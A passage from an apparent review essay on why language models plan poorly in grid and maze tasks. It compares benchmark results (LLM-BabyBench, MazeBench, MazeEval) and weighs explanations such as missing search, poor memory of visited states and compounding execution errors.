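| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 74 | 71 | 13 | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 47 | 32 | 6 | about 9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 68 | 18 | 17 | 2 | under 7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66 | 14 | 5 | 0 | under 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 55 | 5 | 7 | 0 | under 7 |

Kimi-K2.5 correctly predicted the final state after 26 or more actions 93% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 77% of the time. But when a solution needed more than 30 actions, Kimi-K2.5 found a valid plan 36% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 22%. The predictions of the three strongest models were on average at most about half a cell from the true position, but on the most crowded grids their plans ended seven to nine cells from the ball.

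Malek and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can simulate the world well enough to check a plan but cannot reliably produce one. This conclusion does not extend to the Llama and Qwen models, which also failed most of the long predictions and may well lack a usable world model.

The results on Decompose were similar. The models' attempts succeeded 76–89% of the time when OmniBot could add missing subgoals, but only 36–72% of the time when it had to follow the subgoals exactly as written. Under the stricter condition, no model succeeded on any mission that needed ten or more subgoals. On those long missions, the models included 23% of the required door openings. In one of them, GPT-5.4 included the red door that the mission mentioned but left out three other doors on the way. The prompt listed every door, so tracing the plan across the map would have shown that those three were closed.

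Part of this shortfall came from the test itself. To succeed unaided, a plan sometimes had to end with a "drop" that the mission didn't call for. Claude Opus 4.6 also often gave the coordinates of a cell beside a door when OmniBot expected those of the door. With OmniBot's help, it succeeded on 93% of door-opening missions when it gave the door's own cell and 6% when it gave a neighbouring one.

### The L-shaped corridor

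The two Claude models write out their working, which shows a regular procedure for the Plan task. Each model calculates the distance to the target in each direction and proposes an L-shaped corridor. It then checks the list of objects for any in the corridor. If there is one, the model shifts the corridor by a row or a column and checks again. It commits to the first corridor that looks clear.

In one successful response, the model had to go 11 cells east and 14 south. The eastward run was clear, but a ball blocked the southward run in column 15. The model tried column 12 instead, found it clear and used it.

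A small grid shows what this procedure can and cannot find. A is the agent, G is the goal and O is an obstacle. The cell marked "?" may be empty or hold another obstacle.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | · | O | O | O | O | · |
| 3 | · | · | A | · | O | · |
| 4 | · | O | O | ? | O | · |
| 5 | · | · | · | · | · | G |

The goal is three columns to the right and two rows down, so any route takes at least five moves, not counting turns. Going right first fails at column 5, and going down first fails immediately. The next route to try is the one that turns down at column 4. If the cell marked "?" is empty, this route is clear and takes the minimum five moves.

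If that cell holds an obstacle, the shortest route takes nine moves and begins with two to the left, away from the goal. A model that checks only corridors leading towards the goal will not find this route. If it outputs a route through one of those corridors anyway, the agent walks into an obstacle. Checking only these corridors therefore produces a near-optimal route or an invalid one, and rarely a long but valid one.

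Malek and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the length of OmniBot's plan by the length of the model's, for successful plans only. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from nearly 100% on 8×8 grids to 61% on 32×32 grids, but its efficiency fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 97% to 51%, with the same small change in efficiency. The corridor procedure would explain this, because the efficiency score excludes the problems that the procedure cannot solve.

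According to Malek and colleagues, a planner that searched with a fixed budget would return longer and longer routes as the grids grew. Some kinds of search would do that, but a breadth-first search that stopped when its budget ran out would return either a shortest route or nothing, so the models' steady efficiency does not rule out search. The models' written working is better evidence of what they do.

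The corridor account also predicts which problems the models should fail. The next table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, grouped by the detour each problem requires. The detour is the number of actions in OmniBot's plan beyond the minimum on an empty grid.

| Extra actions needed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 96 | 88 | 53 |
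| 4 to 8 | 69 | 56 | 69 | 10 |
| 9 to 16 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 6 |
| 17 or more | 5 | 5 | 29 | 0 |

Problems with large detours also tend to have long solutions, and Malek and colleagues did not separate the two effects. One comparison suggests that crowding matters as well as length. With 120 objects, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 48% of the time on a 24×24 grid and 80% of the time on a 32×32 grid, even though solutions on larger grids are generally longer. The same number of objects leaves more clear corridors on a larger grid.

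However, the models can do more than find a simple L-shaped path. Only 32% of the problems on 32×32 grids needed three extra actions or fewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 61% of its attempts there, so nearly half of its successes must have involved a larger detour. Trying several corridors and rejecting the blocked ones is a narrow form of search, so it is too strong to say that the Claude models do not search. Malek and colleagues also based their account mainly on one response that they read in full, and used a model to help check the account against other responses. Kimi-K2.5 wrote little besides its answers, so its procedure is unknown.

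These failures differ from the ones in GRASP, where GPT-4o and o1-mini took unnecessary steps. The difference may be partly due to the strength of the models, since weaker models also wasted more steps in LLM-BabyBench. Llama-4-Maverick's successful plans had an average efficiency of 0.78 and Llama-4-Scout's 0.71, compared with 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks also differ. GRASP has many targets, so a model could waste steps by visiting them in a bad order, even if it took the most direct path between them. The Plan task has only one target, so a model cannot make that mistake there.

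### Keeping track of rejected routes

On the largest grids, Claude Opus 4.6 did more checking in its failed responses than in its successful ones, using the word "block" an average of 7.9 times compared with 2.5. In one typical failure, the model found an obstacle in row 14, tried rows 13 and 15, found more obstacles and went back to row 14. It tried to step around the first obstacle, met another ball, and then committed to a route without checking the rest of it.

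Malek and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they keep no record of the routes they have already ruled out. Breadth-first search keeps a list of visited positions and another of positions still to explore, so it doesn't repeat work or miss alternatives. If so, giving the models such a record should improve their results, while prompting them to check more carefully should not. Malek and colleagues have not tested either prediction. The word counts support the suggestion only weakly, because a crowded grid causes both more checking and more failures.

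*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) is a precedent for this idea. It describes reasoning models that return to options they have already rejected. In a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried the same calculation, which gave 19. Lu and colleagues attribute such repetition to models not keeping a record of the states they have visited. But they also found models using outdated states and positions outside the problem, which are failures of the world model or of state tracking.

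They also show how an unreliable search can look excellent on short problems. Suppose a solution lies at the end of *d* two-way choices, and the model keeps the necessary branch with probability *q* at each choice after the first. If there are *m* solutions, and the chances of missing them are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With five solutions and a 5% chance of dropping a branch (*q* = 0.95), the model succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 10 but only 34% of the time at a depth of 50. A search that occasionally skips a branch could therefore produce a planning horizon, even if the model doesn't switch to a different method on long problems.

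Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, came close to testing the idea that models lack a record of their search. They gave open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. In one condition, the models kept files listing states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this set-up, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary written reasoning.

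This is evidence against the idea that models only need somewhere to write the record. It is weaker evidence about a record kept by a program, because these models had to maintain the files themselves and often ended up with wrong or incomplete answers. The questions were also about actions and states in general, and few resembled finding a route around obstacles.

The same study supports the broader distinction between simulating and searching. Huang and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate how many separate abilities would explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest explanation that fit well had two abilities, and strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what they change. The second is working out which facts and actions can ever become possible, and what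 every successful plan must pass through. Larger models and written reasoning improved the first ability but hardly improved the second.

One type of question strongly influenced this result. When asked for an action that could never become possible, the models were right only about 3% of the time, and proving that something is impossible is harder than finding one route. But the models also had similar trouble finding answers to questions about which facts are reachable. With written reasoning, they averaged 77% when judging a suggested answer and 29% when producing one. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no judging task, so the real difference in ability is smaller than those figures suggest.

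### What the gap between predicting and planning leaves open

The argument from LLM-BabyBench holds only if the models had an adequate map of the grids on which they failed to plan. Malek and colleagues did not measure this directly, because Predict and Plan used different levels. No Predict problem had more than 20 objects, while the largest Plan grids had up to 180. A model might predict accurately in a nearly empty room and still overlook one ball in a list of 180 objects.

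A model can make some predictions without a map, because counting moves is enough when nothing is in the way. Malek and colleagues point out that the strongest models also did well in worlds with nine rooms, where doors matter. Kimi-K2.5 scored 97% when the doors were unlocked and 96% when one was locked. But counting still gives the correct answer if the action list opens each door at the right moment. Sequences in which the agent sometimes runs into an obstacle would be a better test.

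The failed plans raise a more serious problem for this view. On the 32×32 grids, 95% of Claude Opus 4.6's failed plans included at least one attempt to enter an occupied cell, as did 69% of the failed plans Kimi-K2.5 returned. In one of Kimi-K2.5's plans, the agent's thirteenth action tried to move it into a grey ball whose coordinates were in the prompt. The plan repeated the blocked move eight more times, and the agent finished eight cells from its target. Kimi-K2.5 had written the whole plan in advance, so it had apparently predicted that those moves would work. A lack of search could explain a poor choice of route, but Kimi-K2.5 had also mistaken a blocked route for a clear one.

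The model may have been able to predict the collision but not checked for it. Researchers could test this as in the one-row example, by giving the model its own failed plan as a Predict problem on the same grid. If the model predicted the collision, it would have had a good enough map but failed to use it while planning. Using the same grid would also remove the difference in levels.

The models also spent very different amounts of time reasoning. Malek and colleagues left extended reasoning at its default setting and describe the results as single-pass planning. That description fits GPT-5.4, which averaged 4 to 8 seconds, much better than Kimi-K2.5, which averaged 223 to 308 seconds. GPT-5.4's horizon of nine actions is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with more reasoning. Kimi-K2.5's longer reasoning may explain why it handled the largest detours better than the Claude models,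 though the models differ in many other ways.

Kimi-K2.5's score on the largest grids also understates how well it plans. It returned no response in 28 of 240 attempts, which Malek and colleagues counted as failures. Excluding them would raise its success rate from 62% to 70%. Some of the remaining failures could come from small mistakes in carrying out a long plan, even if the model's map and search were both sound.

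### Do models need an outside checker?

Subbarao Kambhampati is the best-known advocate of a wider claim, that language models can propose plans but need an outside program to check them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are a useful, if unreliable, source of knowledge about what actions do, but cannot assemble those actions into a working plan by themselves.

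In tests by Kambhampati and colleagues, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. In Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved one. Because the problems' logical structure had not changed, they inferred that the model was retrieving plans similar to ones it had seen instead of working them out.

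Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that models cannot check their own plans. When GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, it was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct one. They therefore proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model suggests a plan, outside programs test it, and the model uses their feedback to try again.

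This position is stronger than the one Malek and colleagues take. Both groups doubt that models can reliably find plans, but Malek and colleagues think the best models can simulate a plan well enough to check it. In their results on the Plan task, a single attempt by Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 75% of the time, but at least one of its three attempts succeeded on 95% of the problems. An outside program that tested all three plans and picked a valid one could therefore raise the success rate from 75% to 95%.

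Classical planners are programs built to search for plans. For a time, comparisons with them supported the claim that language models cannot plan alone. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on problems in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, solved 63%, while the planner Fast Downward solved 98%. On problems where robots tidy objects on a two-dimensional grid, no model solved more than 5%, while Fast Downward solved 89%.

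The strongest models have since caught up. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with a 2026 model) tested models and planners on 360 new problems of eight types. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on ordinary hardware. The table shows how many problems each solved, including in a version where random strings replaced all the names.

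| Model or planner | Standard | Random names | Sokoban, standard (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 15 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 22 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 15 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan by themselves was a fair description of GPT-4, but it is wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Retrieval does not fully explain Gemini's success. Its reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight problem types even when random names replaced the normal ones. On the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than it did with the normal names.

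A checker is still useful, because Gemini left 115 of the standard problems unsolved and cannot guarantee that its plans are valid. Outside help benefits some models more than others. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a system built around PDDL greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on an older set of planning problems, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

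A model that knows a general recipe can find valid plans without much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This works for any number of blocks, but it can take more moves than necessary. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem, far beyond any planning horizon in LLM-BabyBench, so length alone does not make a model fail.

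Such recipes are less useful in Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the problem impossible. The planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22 of these problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15, which is what we would expect if the model searched less thoroughly. But Gemini solved 25 problems in which robots paint floor tiles, and the planner solved 21, so Gemini is not weak on grids in general. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

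## The view that memory and test conditions cause the failures

In a March 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 mazes with its written reasoning switched off and 91 when allowed a moderate amount of reasoning. The low score can't mean that the model was unable to solve such mazes, because it solved most of them once it could reason in writing.

A third explanation of bad routes, based on results like this, is that models can represent a space and search it, but some tests don't let them reason long enough to do so. On this view, models also lose track of where they are or what they have already tried during long tasks. If so, longer reasoning and better records of positions and past attempts should improve the routes without any change to the model.

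### Searching in writing

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) describes the benchmark, MazeBench, which contains 110 computer-generated pictures of mazes. The core set has 100 mazes on grids of up to 13×13, and the other ten are harder mazes on 20×20 grids. An answer counts as correct only if the model correctly states whether any route reaches the treasure, how long the shortest route is, and which moves it takes. The first version covered 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A revision added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026.

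The table shows how many of the 100 core mazes each model solved. A dash marks a setting that Rodríguez Salgado did not test.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | – |

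The scores without reasoning are even worse than they look, because 28 of the core mazes have no route to the treasure, and a program that always answered "no route" would have scored 28. GPT-5.4 answered that a route existed in 25 of those 28 mazes.

With reasoning on, the models first copy the picture into a text grid, then look for a route through the text. The clearest examples come from the Claude models, which wrote out their working even with the reasoning setting off. On one 8×8 maze, Claude Opus 4.6 listed each row as walls and open cells. It then tried a route, hit a wall, tried other routes, compared their lengths and chose an 11-move route.

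Rodríguez Salgado calls this breadth-first search in prose, but that example is closer to trial and error than to a systematic search outwards from the start. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 clearly generated several routes and compared them, using the text it had already written as its memory of both the map and the rejected routes. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is less direct, mainly that its success rises with the amount of reasoning it is allowed.

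The model still failed on that maze because it had copied the 8×8 grid as 10×10. To measure the effect of such misreading, Rodríguez Salgado gave two Claude models the correct text grid instead of the picture. At the same low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 mazes instead of 2, and Opus 4.7 solved 90 instead of 31. The Claude models' low scores on pictures therefore came mostly from a faulty world model of each maze, which more room to reason could not fix.

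Search of this kind uses many tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. GPT-5.4 wrote about 90 tokens per maze with reasoning off, little more than the answer itself, and about 2,650 at the medium setting. Total tokens divided by mazes solved came to 1,096 for GPT-5.5 at the low setting, 2,172 at medium, and 15,171 for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 53 mazes.

GPT-5.5 at the medium setting solved four of the ten 20×20 mazes. Three of those four had no route, so the model found an accepted route in only one of the seven mazes that had one. Rodríguez Salgado takes this as evidence that the written search stops when the token budget runs out. Two of the six failures fit that explanation because the response hit the 8,192-token limit. In another failure, the model wrongly declared that no route existed.

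In the remaining three, GPT-5.5 gave the correct length of the shortest route, but its list of moves did not match an accepted answer. It may have made a mistake while writing out the moves, or it may have given a valid route that was marked wrong, because the answer key holds at most 50 shortest routes for each maze and a large grid can have many more.

### Does written search count as planning?

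Rodríguez Salgado doubts that it does. The argument is that people trace a route through a maze by eye in seconds, while models work through it step by step in thousands of tokens. The models also seem to have no other method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a text grid even when instructed to trace the path visually and not to build one. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with that prompt and 19 with the normal one.

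This argument is mainly about whether models plan as people do, and the study has no human timings for comparison. If search means generating and comparing several action sequences before choosing one, written search qualifies. So does the breadth-first search of an ordinary route-finding program, which doesn't process the maze as a person would either. The number of tokens affects how much compute a plan takes, but not whether the process counts as planning.

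The doubt is stronger when it is about where the map is. A model that has written out the rows of a maze can look up a cell instead of remembering it, so a high score measures the model together with its notes. That is enough for getting a robot to its destination, but anyone asking whether the network itself holds a cognitive map has to consider the scores without reasoning, the best of which was 15.

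Those scores are hard to interpret because a network can do only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up several numbers in a list and add them in a single answer. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six. The median shortest route in MazeBench takes 12 moves, so a model with a perfect map could still fail to trace a route of that length in a single pass.

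GPT-5.4's results on MazeBench's simplest mazes fit this explanation. Without reasoning, it solved all eight of the empty or nearly empty ones, where the route is a straight line, so it could evidently find the start and the goal in the picture. But it solved only one of 15 in which a quarter of the cells were walls. A nearly empty maze does not test whether a model sees the walls correctly, so the easy mazes alone don't establish Rodríguez Salgado's conclusion that the failure was entirely in planning. Better evidence for that conclusion is that GPT-5.4 solved 14 of the same 15 pictures with medium reasoning.

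### Going round in circles

MazeBench shows the whole maze at once, but many agents discover a space as they move through it and need a record of where they have been.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction with openings to the east and west. The goal is to the east, but the eastern opening leads to a dead end one cell away, and the only route to the goal starts to the west. The agent steps east because that brings it closer to the goal, finds the dead end and steps back. Without a record of the visit, it faces the same choice with the same information, so it steps east again. It can repeat this indefinitely while correctly predicting the result of every move. If it kept a record, it would waste two moves and then go west.

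In *MazeEval*, Einarsson (2025) tested eight models on mazes they had to discover as they moved. At each step, a model received its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates and the number of open cells in each direction, and chose one move. A run failed if the model visited any cell ten times or made 3*n*² moves in an *n*×*n* maze. Einarsson used five mazes of each size from 5×5 to 15×15 and stopped testing a model at the first size where it failed all five.

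OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15. According to the paper's abstract, it navigated perfectly up to 30×30, but the only result Einarsson reports above 15×15 is a side test in which o3 solved a 30×30 maze and failed on a 40×40 one. The other models did much worse beyond 9×9. Claude Sonnet 4 solved nothing larger than 12×12, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nothing larger than 11×11, and GPT-4o nothing larger than 8×8.

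Every failed run ended because the model had visited one cell ten times. The rules made some revisiting inevitable in failed runs, since a run could end only at the goal or at one of the two limits, and 3*n*² moves among *n*² cells must repeat some cells. The models could still have failed by wandering widely until their moves ran out, but they all went round in small circles instead. Claude Opus 4 averaged 6.8 returns to visited cells in 5×5 mazes and 68.6 in 12×12 mazes. Failed runs averaged fewer than one collision with a wall, so the models could predict what a single move would do.

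The simple version of the memory explanation has a problem here, because every prompt listed the cells visited so far and what the model had seen from each, and ended with a warning about loops. To use that list at a junction, a model has to work out which openings it has not yet tried and how to get back to one of them. Most of the models apparently did not do this. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons at length before answering, as o3 does, so reasoning alone was not enough.

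The language of the prompt also affected performance. When Einarsson gave the instructions in Icelandic, the largest maze that Claude Sonnet 4 solved fell from 12×12 to 8×8, and the largest that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved fell from 11×11 to 8×8. The difference across all the models was statistically significant, but with only five mazes per size, no single model's difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. The mazes and coordinates were the same in both languages, so some of the failures in Icelandic were due to the test conditions.

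### Turning a history into a summary

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that many failures other researchers attribute to a missing world model occur because agents have a long list of past moves but no summary they can act on. They say agents lack a *sufficient statistic* of their history, meaning a summary that keeps everything from the past that matters for the next decision. In a maze, it would contain the agent's position, the layout it has discovered and the openings it has not tried. Two agents with the same summary should make the same choice, even if they gathered the information in a different order. A language model reads the whole transcript, so a difference in order or wording may change what it does.

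If an agent cannot be sure of the current state, its summary is a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the belief *b* changes to

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where the sum covers every state *s* that the agent might have been in. T is the transition rule, here the probability that the action leads from *s* to *s′*. Z is the probability of observing *o* in the new state. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

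Chattopadhayay and Halder had a program do this calculation and showed GPT-4o only the resulting probabilities. In their simplest test, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1 but gives a hint that is right 85% of the time. Opening a door after one hint loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After two hints that agree, the chance of being right is about 97%, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average.

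When GPT-4o saw only the latest hint, it opened a door immediately in every run and chose the safe one in 32 of 40. It also chose the safe door in 32 of 40 runs when it kept its own summary in words. With the program's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 runs. That improvement may not be reliable, because the model succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs in a separate batch with the same set-up. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the three methods' scores were too close to tell apart.

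Chattopadhayay and Halder also did not run the comparison most important to the argument, a planned test of an agent that received the full history, so they have not shown that a summary works better than a transcript. Their program used the true transition rule to calculate the probabilities, so it supplied a world model along with the summary, and either could have caused an improvement.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, using grids that agents discover cell by cell. Some cells contain tasks, and an agent completes a task by visiting its cell after finishing any prerequisite tasks. An agent makes an exploration error when it wastes a move while it needs to find new cells. It makes an exploitation error when it wastes a move while it knows where to find a task it could complete. If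 both exploring and completing a known task would be useful, a wasted move counts as both errors.

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell. That rule alone would miss an agent that shuttles between two useful cells without reaching either, since every step brings it closer to one of them, so Park and colleagues also keep a second count. This count restarts whenever the agent enters a new cell or completes a task. It adds up the loops the agent has closed, each crossing of the same passage after the first two, and each visit to the same cell after the first two. They allow two crossings because an agent that enters a dead end has to come back out. When there are several useful cells, a move that raises this count is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

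Across 13 models, the rate of exploration errors closely predicted success (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit), while the rate of exploitation errors predicted almost none of it (R² = 0.006). Some difference was likely, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time, so not all models had this difficulty.

Park and colleagues then had a program record the layout and tasks discovered so far, and gave this record to two weaker models. The models could have worked out everything in it from their own transcripts. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Both models also needed over a quarter fewer steps when they succeeded.

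This is the best evidence that a poor summary of the past causes redundant steps. It also helps explain why Huang and colleagues saw so little benefit from records that models had to keep themselves. But the program's record included the cells the agent had not yet visited, which is one of the lists a breadth-first search keeps. The models therefore had help with search as well as memory, though they still had to choose their own moves.

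The form of a record can matter as much as its contents. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents explore images of handwritten digits that they can only partly see. A text record did not stop them from going in circles, but replacing it with a grid map cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's revisit rate from 16.3% to 6.1%. On a harder level, GPT-5.6-Terra still had a revisit rate of 46.1% with the map. Claude-5-Fable covered slightly more of the digits with the text record than with the map. In interactive games, keeping a model's earlier reasoning available between moves has also raised scores.

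### Small errors over many steps

A model with a good map and a good plan can still make a mistake while carrying out the plan. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *L* steps without error with probability *p^L*. Its success rate falls to one half at a length of ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is 69 steps if *p* is 0.99 and 693 if *p* is 0.999. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

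Sinha and colleagues isolated this kind of failure by removing the need to plan. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs had an error.

The formula assumes that *p* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues found that the first two assumptions were wrong for models that answered directly. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer did not.

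Results from Malek and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many planning failures such errors explain. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly predicted the outcome of lists of 26 or more actions 77% of the time. Treating each list as 26 actions long gives a per-action accuracy of *p* = 0.77^(1/26), or about 0.99. If the model is as reliable on each action when it writes a plan, it should solve about 77% of the problems whose solutions take 21 to 30 actions, but it solved 48%. Execution errors would then explain about 23 of the 52 percentage points of failure, leaving 29 for other causes.

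Even 23 points may be an overestimate. Some of the lists were longer than 26 actions, so the true *p* is probably above 0.99. On lists of 16 to 25 actions, the model was right 92% of the time, which implies a *p* of about 0.996 and a success rate of about 90% on the same planning problems. The first calculation leaves a similar gap for Kimi-K2.5, which had an expected success rate of 93% but achieved 60%, and for GPT-5.4, which had an expected rate of 48% but achieved 8%.

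The weakest assumption is that writing a step is no harder than following one, since the planning grids could be far more crowded than the prediction grids. For errors in individual steps to explain all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, its error rate would have to rise from about 1% per action to 2.8%, which is possible on a crowded grid. The rate seen in the prediction test is therefore too low to explain all the failures, but a higher rate might. Testing prediction on the planning grids would show which rate is right.

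### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers argued over a similar question in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.

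As the puzzles grew, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had a budget of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests. One puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution for six or more pairs, but the researchers had scored models as failing those versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000.

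The objection about the river crossing is decisive, because failure on an impossible puzzle is not evidence about a model's ability. The token limit is a much weaker explanation. Lawsen acknowledges that 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, but most of the models failed before nine. The solution for eight disks has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for hundreds of moves. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

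Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to execution errors, since the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 28% of the time with seven disks, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly without any change in how the model works. Execution errors do not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, and that finding remains the strongest part of Apple's case.

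The task length at which models fail has also increased quickly. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A fixed procedure determines every step of that task, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so neither result measures how well a model chooses between routes.

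## The view that models learn shortcuts that are neither map nor search

An agent can often get through a maze by moving toward the goal. This shortcut requires no map of the walls and no comparison of routes, but it fails when the agent meets a dead end. Li and colleagues' models often relied on it when they answered without written reasoning.

A fourth explanation of bad routes is that models learn whatever predicts their training data most easily, which is mostly rules of thumb. Some of these rules use a little of both map and search, as when Claude models tried L-shaped corridors in LLM-BabyBench, so the question of which one is missing may have no clear answer. Researchers have tested this idea on small networks trained from scratch, because they can then control all of the training data.

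### Training on wandering and training on routes

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Each training example described a walk across a 4×4 grid as alternating cell names and directions. The two-letter names changed with every grid, so a model could not memorise them and had to work out the layout from the walk.

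The random-walk model trained on walks of 120 steps and learned only to continue a walk with a legal move and the name of the next cell, without a goal to reach. The shortest-path model was given a walk that visited all 16 cells exactly once, followed by a start and a goal, and learned to write a shortest path between them. A mixed model began as a copy of the shortest-path model and then trained on the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

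On 5×5 grids, larger than any it had trained on, the random-walk model predicted a legal next step 98.3% of the time. It also always returned to the start correctly after a tour of every cell. The shortest-path model was perfect on the task it had trained for but scored 0% when the walk had a different length. On 5×5 grids, it found 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the opposite edge. The mixed model found 78% of those paths and scored above 97% on its own task, but averaged 42% over all 5×5 problems and 17% on 6×6 grids.

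Baumgartner and colleagues then looked for a map inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple regression, to read each cell's row and column from the random-walk model's activations. At layer 8 of 12, the probe accounted for about 93% of the variation in the coordinates, and the directions that encoded row and column were almost at right angles to each other. In the shortest-path model, by contrast, cells that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid had nearly identical representations. Because that model gave correct paths, its activations must still have differed between such cells, so the similarity may hold only for the main patterns in the activations.

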